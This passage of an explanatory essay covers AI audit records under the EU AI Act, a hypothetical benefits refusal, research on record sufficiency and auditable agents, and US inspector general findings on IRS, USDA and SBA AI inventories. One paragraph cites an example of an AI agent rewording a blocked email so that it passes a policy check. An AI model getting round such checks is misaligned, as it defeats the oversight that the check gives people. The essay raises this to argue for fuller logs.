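| Build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | 12 |
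| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | 19 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | 26 |
| Monitor the system in use; report risks and serious incidents | Deployer | 26 |
| Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Provider | 72 |
| Assess the system before putting it on the market | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | 43 |

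Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for benefits software, so Ruth's supplier could largely decide whether its log shows where the "10" came from.

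The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Ruth phoned in March and the tribunal ruled in October. If the supplier and the agency had kept the log for only six months, they would have deleted it in September, before anyone independent had looked at her case. An agency that knows its appeals take seven months should keep logs longer, but the Act leaves the agency to decide how much longer.

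An agency has good reasons not to keep everything. EU data protection law generally allows organisations to hold identifiable personal data only for as long as they need it, and Ruth's records reveal her health and income. The longer the agency keeps them, the greater the risk that they leak or that someone uses them for another purpose. The agency could keep full records until the appeal period and any appeal had ended, then keep only a random sample for auditors. If an outsider drew 300 of 10,000 claims before the deletion, the agency could delete the detailed logs of the other 97%.

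Organisations that have something to lose from a bad result also do most of the monitoring after release. The provider evaluates whether its own system still meets the Act's requirements, using data that deployers may supply, and deployers monitor the system following the provider's instructions. A company that defined sepsis by hospital bills could diligently collect performance data for years while still using that flawed definition.

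### Who assesses the system

For most listed uses, including hiring, education and benefits, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and does not need outside approval.

Biometric systems may need assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. The provider can avoid this by fully applying recognised technical standards, if suitable ones exist. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

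The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it. The body must be independent of the provider and can't have helped design the system, but it may still hope for the provider's next contract, as the auditors in Gujarat did. National authorities can withdraw its approval, which gives it some reason to be strict. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

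The EU relied on self-assessment because certifiers had limited experience with such systems, according to the Act's preamble, which restricts outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses. But even when a notified body (an outside certifier) does the assessment, it examines the system and the provider's quality management, and doesn't have to take a random sample of refused claimants and decide their cases again. The Act doesn't impose a general duty to have outcomes independently audited.

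Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs. A log that the provider could rewrite without detection would satisfy it and would score 1 for evidence under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol.

Public authorities have stronger powers than private auditors. They can demand logs and technical documents from providers, obtain the data used to train and test a system, and, if those aren't enough, ask for the source code. A large company that gives them misleading information risks a fine of €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could use these powers to conduct an outcome audit, but it doesn't have to, and it can't obtain records that the provider never made.

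*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) notes that Article 86 entitles people affected by some high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation might have helped Ruth a great deal. Her letter gave insufficient evidence as the only reason, and if she had learned that the agency was counting ten hours of work every week, she could have corrected that immediately. But an auditor can't rely on these explanations to find claimants who never ask for one.

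### A log entry and a question it cannot answer

The supplier's log entry for Ruth's claim might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | 48213 |
| Time | 14 March, 02:14:07 |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Hours worked per week | 10 |
| Score | 81 |
| Reason | Hours inconsistent with stated condition |
| Action | Sent to queue for closer checks |

Suppose the agency has a rule that a caseworker must consider the claimant's own account before refusing a claim. The entry doesn't show whether Ruth's caseworker did this, because it has no field for what the caseworker read or heard. Signing the entry would protect the 81 from later changes but wouldn't show whether the caseworker followed the rule.

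*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such questions as *undecidable*. An auditor who checks a record against a rule can find that someone complied, that someone broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant records contain it, the result is always undecidable, no matter how many entries like Ruth's are added. The paper is about AI agents, but the reasoning applies to any log.

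It sets out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, and Ruth's entry meets none of them.

| What the auditor needs to know | What the entry shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The score and the hours | The refusal, and the other inputs to the score |
| In what context | The queue the claim entered | The phone call, and anything that happened in the queue |
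| Whether it followed the rules | Nothing | The rule, and whether the caseworker considered Ruth's account |
| Who was responsible | The model version | The clerk and the caseworker |
| Whether the record is trustworthy | Nothing | A signature or an outside witness |

Context is easy to overlook when each entry looks complete. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from a successful attempt to get round the check. An empty field is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that a step never took place or that nobody recorded it. The agency's form should therefore make the caseworker choose between "heard the recording" and "did not hear the recording".

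Better logging doesn't have to slow software down much. In the paper's test, checking each action in advance and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Caseworkers take longer to record their reasons. If they spent five extra minutes doing so on each of 10,000 claims, that would add up to 833 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

The method covers only rules that a machine can check. Even if a perfect log showed that the caseworker heard the recording, consulted the right guidance and got his supervisor's approval, the decision to refuse Ruth could still be wrong.

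### Recording a decision that required judgement

No formula can decide whether ten hours of work in a good week is inconsistent with a back condition that comes and goes. Brandes calls a claim *unsettled* when neither direct inspection nor mechanically applying an agreed rule can decide it, for example because the evidence is incomplete. Organisations often keep the evidence and the outcome of such decisions but lose the reasoning that led from one to the other. Later readers then see only a status, such as "refused", and may read more into it than the decision-maker meant. Another department might take Ruth's "refused" status as a finding that she had lied about her hours.

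To be sufficient in Brandes's sense, a record has to be true and has to let someone who has only the record and the items it cites do four things:

- explain why the decision-maker assigned the status
- see what the status can and cannot be relied on for
- work through the decision again, or see why that is impossible
- challenge it

A sufficient record in Ruth's case could be short. The caseworker could write that he refused the claim because ten hours of work a week seemed inconsistent with her condition, and name the rule he applied. He could add that he had not heard the call or checked whether her hours varied, that he was making no finding about her honesty, and that she could appeal to the tribunal. The refusal would still be wrong, but an auditor could find the reason for it in a minute.

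The caseworker would also have to write his note when he made the decision. Brandes draws on US administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. If the caseworker wrote his note in September, with the tribunal hearing approaching, nobody could tell whether it described his thinking in March or a defence he had thought of since. The cases in Brandes's paper concern objects, such as an image released for a campaign, so applying the paper to benefit decisions extends it, but late reasons pose the same problem.

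Software can check only a small part of this. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, put one defect in each copy, and ran them through a program that checks a record's format. The program rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all blank. An agency could therefore report that 100% of its records had passed validation when none of them explained anything. More sophisticated checks would still accept a false explanation if it was well written.

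Real records can also be incomplete. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and send a copy to a public database. Brandes compared the database's format with ten questions that a decision record should answer. The format covered four fully and two partly. It had no place for the other four, which include why the matter was unsettled and how to challenge the decision. In a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, only two addressed any of those four in free text, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so another reader might count somewhat differently. Users may also have received information about appeals that the public copy leaves out.

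Stricter requirements can encourage people to make records look good. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, put events in more favourable categories, or falsified records outright. An auditor should therefore compare some decision records with artifacts the decision-maker didn't write.

### Five uses of AI at the US tax agency

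In the United States, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has already looked for records of this kind at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found many missing. TIGTA issued its report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

The auditors examined five AI uses that the IRS classes as high-impact and that help it choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the current federal rules. Only one of the five had documents showing how staff had tested the quality of the data.

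IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that their teams had checked the data and found it suitable. They may well have done so, but without records, an outsider can't tell whether the four teams tested their data thoroughly, badly or not at all. The question about Ruth's caseworker was undecidable in the same way. The missing records matter here because all five uses draw on a data warehouse that, according to its own web page, users should not rely on in place of the original systems for operational decisions. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, the responsible unit agreed that better documentation would probably improve its decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority.

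The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. In its reply of 21 September, it said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026 and had introduced standard data-quality procedures on 13 July. The federal deadline for the assessments was April 2026, and agencies are supposed to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. IRS managers said that as of July they had not received implementation guidance from the Treasury.

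An assessment completed in November could still lead the IRS to fix a model, but it can't show that anyone considered the risks before the model began to influence which taxpayers the agency examined.

TIGTA looked at five of the 225 uses in the inventory, so its findings don't give a rate for the whole agency. The findings concern paperwork, not whether the models picked the right taxpayers, so this was not an outcome audit. In a 2025 report, TIGTA came closer to addressing outcomes when it proposed that the IRS use examination results to oversee its AI case-selection models. Those results would have the selective labels problem, though, so the IRS would also need to examine some returns at random.

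### Systems missing from the list

An auditor can't sample decisions from a system that nobody has disclosed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. But GAO found that the inventory omitted several tools that officials said they were using to help build criminal cases.

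The US Department of Agriculture had a similar problem. Its 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation, but 73 of them had no security authorisation and did not appear in the department's security records, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The department compiled the inventory by asking its offices to report their own uses once a year, so its inspector general could not confirm that the list was complete. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a risk assessment and an authorisation before any AI enters the department's network. Enforcing this would give the department a second list to compare with the inventory.

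An agency can also disagree with its auditor about which systems need close attention. The Small Business Administration left a pilot project to detect pandemic loan fraud out of its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that the inspector general considered the project high-impact, while managers said it did not qualify, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The same dispute could arise in the EU, where a provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even if it falls under a listed use, as long as it documents why. Systems that profile people cannot use that exception, and a score like Ruth's should count as profiling.

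Contracts can help an auditor find what an inventory leaves out. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir, which federal contracting documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Anyone comparing those documents with the inventory would have had a reason to ask about the deal. A search of contracts won't reveal a model that an agency's own staff built, or a free tool that a caseworker uses without telling anyone, so the auditor would also have to ask the people who do the work.
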